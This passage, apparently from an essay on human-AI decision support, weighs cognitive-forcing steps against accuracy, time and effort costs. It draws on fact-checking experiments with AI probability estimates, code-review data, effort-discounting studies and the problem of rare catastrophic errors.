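But cutting review time could lose more time than it saves. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (August 2026) reports that, compared with human-written changes, AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many comment threads that developers had to resolve before submitting the code. Developers later reversed the AI-written changes less often. The extra scrutiny may have caught problems that would otherwise have reached users, although the figures alone can't establish this.

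*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) develops a theory of code review from practitioners' online comments. It proposes that a heavier load lowers reviewers' motivation, and that skepticism about AI code makes review more thorough but slower. If so, adding a forcing step to every change could reduce the motivation reviewers need for the step to work.

### Letting the AI's answer stand

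People do better to accept the AI's answer when they would be right less often than the AI, even after seeing its advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such cases in fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

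When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment clearly added something. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had simply gone with the more likely answer. In September 2024, the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work with new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human seconds per statement |
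|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| AI | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 |

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points and more than halved the human time, compared with having people decide every statement with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining statements added an average of four seconds per statement and had no significant effect on accuracy.

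The experiment had no forcing condition, but the participants' main mistake was giving too much weight to their own information, so a step that pushed them toward their own judgment could have made this worse. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Showing the AI's confidence therefore shifted time toward the uncertain cases without any rationing.

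In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, replaced GPT-4o. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. People would do better than Sol on 13.9% of statements, but giving them those statements would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 points. Out of every 1,000 statements, people would decide 139, which would take about 104 minutes at 45 seconds each. That would produce four more right answers, or one for every 26 minutes of work. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

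These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might add more than they did.

An AI's good record justifies leaving its answers unchecked only as long as the AI keeps performing well. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a way to check this in fraud detection. A company automates only the cases where recent randomized audits support doing so, and analysts handle the rest. The audits use some of the time that automation saves, but they can reveal errors in cases that nobody would otherwise have reviewed.

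### New evidence, a second person or no AI

When the answer depends on a missing fact, looking it up is a better use of time than thinking longer. In the fact-checking experiment, people who didn't consult outside sources were especially overconfident. Web access also raised the accuracy of the AI, Sol, from about 80% to 86%.

The new information has to arrive in time to be useful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, describes how clinicians weigh the benefit of waiting for more information against the delay. It suggests that AI could help by summarizing information as well as recommending a decision. A forced pause that gives clinicians nothing new to consider seems hard to justify in that setting.

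Asking a second person works best when that person knows different things or makes different mistakes. If both people have seen the same scan and AI output, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats information that overlaps with an AI's as independent, and so counts some of it twice. In this model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the person does better without its advice. A colleague who had seen the same material could mislead someone in the same way.

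*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers several people or AI systems that each give a well-calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns these into a yes-or-no answer. The rule can do at least as well as the least accurate of them in every possible situation only if it always follows the same one, except perhaps when another is completely certain. The probabilities alone therefore can't guarantee that combining them will help. A hospital that knows which mistakes its radiologists and its AI tend to make could still benefit from combining their judgments. It could also save time by limiting second opinions to doubtful cases.

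Working unaided makes sense when the AI saves little time or when its mistakes are hard to ignore. It may save little time on very short texts, since people wrote a paragraph faster alone than with any of the forced chatbots. Its mistakes were hard to ignore in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. When the AI was unconfident and wrong, students who never saw its prediction were right 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% for those who did. A designer can't pick out only the cases where the AI is wrong, but can withhold its answer whenever its confidence is low. In the fact-checking experiment, this lost almost no accuracy.

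### What effort is worth

The last term in the formula, *f*, is the hardest to measure. Researchers can estimate it through effort discounting, which measures how much pay people will give up to avoid a demanding task. A NASA-TLX score can't be used for this because nobody knows how to convert its points to dollars.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, had 25 younger and 25 older adults watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matched an earlier letter. In the easiest version, they compared it with the letter just before, and in the harder versions, with one further back. People then chose between repeating a harder version for $2.00 and repeating the easiest for a smaller sum, which started at $1.00. The researchers lowered the easy task's pay each time someone chose it and raised it each time they chose the hard one. Each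 change was half the size of the last, so after six choices the two offers were about equally attractive.

On average, younger adults valued $2.00 for the version that involved remembering letters four back as highly as $0.98 for the easiest version, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the extra effort. Older adults would give up $1.60. All versions took the same time, so none of this money was for saving time. If a repeat was as long as a practice run, about four or five minutes, the younger adults gave up more than 20 cents a minute, compared with the roughly 17 cents a minute they were paid to take part. People can therefore give up as much money to avoid effort as they are paid for their time, although most forcing steps are probably much less demanding than this task.

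Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adapted the method to AI advice. They asked 76 people to choose between earning 100 credits for solving mazes with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for solving them with an explanation as well. People gave up about 19 credits more for an explanation highlighted on the maze than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones. A hundred credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes, so 19 credits came to about 2 cents.

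The exact amounts are doubtful because the paper's formula for adjusting the pay doesn't match the description in the text. Under the printed formula, when people choose the easier option twice in a row, its pay goes up the second time. If the software worked this way, someone who always chose the explanation would have ended at about 33 credits instead of near zero. The study would then have understated how much that person valued the explanation.

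Researchers could price a forcing step in the same way, by letting people choose between reviewing cases with the step and reviewing them without it for less pay. Both options would need to take the same total time, or the price would include the value of time as well as effort. Paying for accuracy would also help, since people may skip a step if its benefits go to someone else. In another experiment by Vasconcelos et al., with 114 people, overreliance was lower when participants earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. Better rewards for accuracy might therefore replace some forcing, at least when answers can be checked quickly.

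Using a single value of *f* for everyone would ignore large differences between people. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* links enjoyment of effortful thinking to a preference for harder tasks, so *f* could be close to zero or even negative for some people. Ratings of effort may also be the wrong basis for *f*. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that people's discomfort during a memory task predicted whether they were willing to repeat it, but the effort they felt did not. An irritating step may therefore put people off more than a demanding one.

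There is also a risk of counting the same cost twice. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue that felt effort signals opportunity cost. People can use the mental processes that control attention for only a few things at once, so a demanding task keeps them from doing something else. On this view, *t* × *v* already includes part of *f*.

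The overlap is probably limited, because the two terms can refer to different alternatives. *Feeling the force* (2018) gives daydreaming as an example of what a demanding task prevents. A nurse may feel the loss of a chance to daydream, while the hospital loses the nurse's time with the next patient. Under the model the paper describes, the longer people continue with a task for a fixed reward, the less well that reward compares with what they give up. A forcing question would then be a greater burden late in a shift than at the start.

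Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject the idea that effort signals cost. They point out that a difficult book stops feeling effortful once it becomes absorbing, which suggests that effort reflects cost relative to benefit. But cycling up a steep hill stays effortful however good the party at the top will be, which suggests that effort reflects absolute cost. They also argue that some costs influence decisions without feeling effortful. A child who keeps watching television may risk trouble at school, but watching takes no effort. In their view, people feel effort when they resist an urge, such as the urge to stop when they are tired or bored.

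If they are right, people's sense of effort is a poor guide to *v*. A 30-second wait could feel easy even when the time would be very valuable if used another way, so designers would have to estimate the value of the lost time separately.

### What accuracy per minute leaves out

A short experiment will rarely include the worst errors. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake in one of every 2,000 cases, and each mistake does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes of work. If forcing catches 30% of these mistakes, it saves an average of 0.3 × 5,000 / 2,000 = 0.75 minutes per case, which would justify adding a 45-second step to every case, ignoring the effort it takes. But a study in which 100 people judge 20 cases each would include only about one such mistake, so it would provide almost no evidence about whether forcing catches them.

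The 30% figure is the weak point of this argument, because people may catch a smaller share of errors that they almost never see, especially if they have learned to click through the step. Flags don't solve the problem if the AI makes its worst mistakes confidently. Random audits or a minimum review time for every case would give people some chance of finding these errors, and audits would also help measure how often they occur.

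Accountability can be a reason for cognitive forcing even where accuracy isn't. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make the final decisions in some settings. In their experiment, having people make every final decision would have been 2.6 points less accurate and taken nearly 25 seconds longer per statement than the best policy that let the AI decide some cases. A decide-first design would add to that time, but it would record what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

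A record of a person's confirmation is useful only if that person had a real chance to disagree. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* suggests that institutions may need clear policies on the authority and legal protection of people who use AI tools. Without such policies, a forced confirmation could mainly shift the blame for an AI error onto the person who gave it.

Forcing might also help people keep the skills they need to check AI output. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that AI doesn't reduce the expertise that proofs require, because someone still has to recognize quickly what is wrong with a faulty one. If people lose that ability, the catch rate *c* will fall over time, and a calculation based on today's rate will undervalue practice.

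There is little evidence that forcing preserves skill. In the programming studies, students who used forcing techniques did not do significantly better when they later worked without AI. Regular practice without AI during quiet periods, when *v* is low, might maintain the same skills without slowing urgent work. An experiment could compare the two by giving one group time for forcing steps and another group the same amount of time for unaided practice, then testing both without AI some months later.
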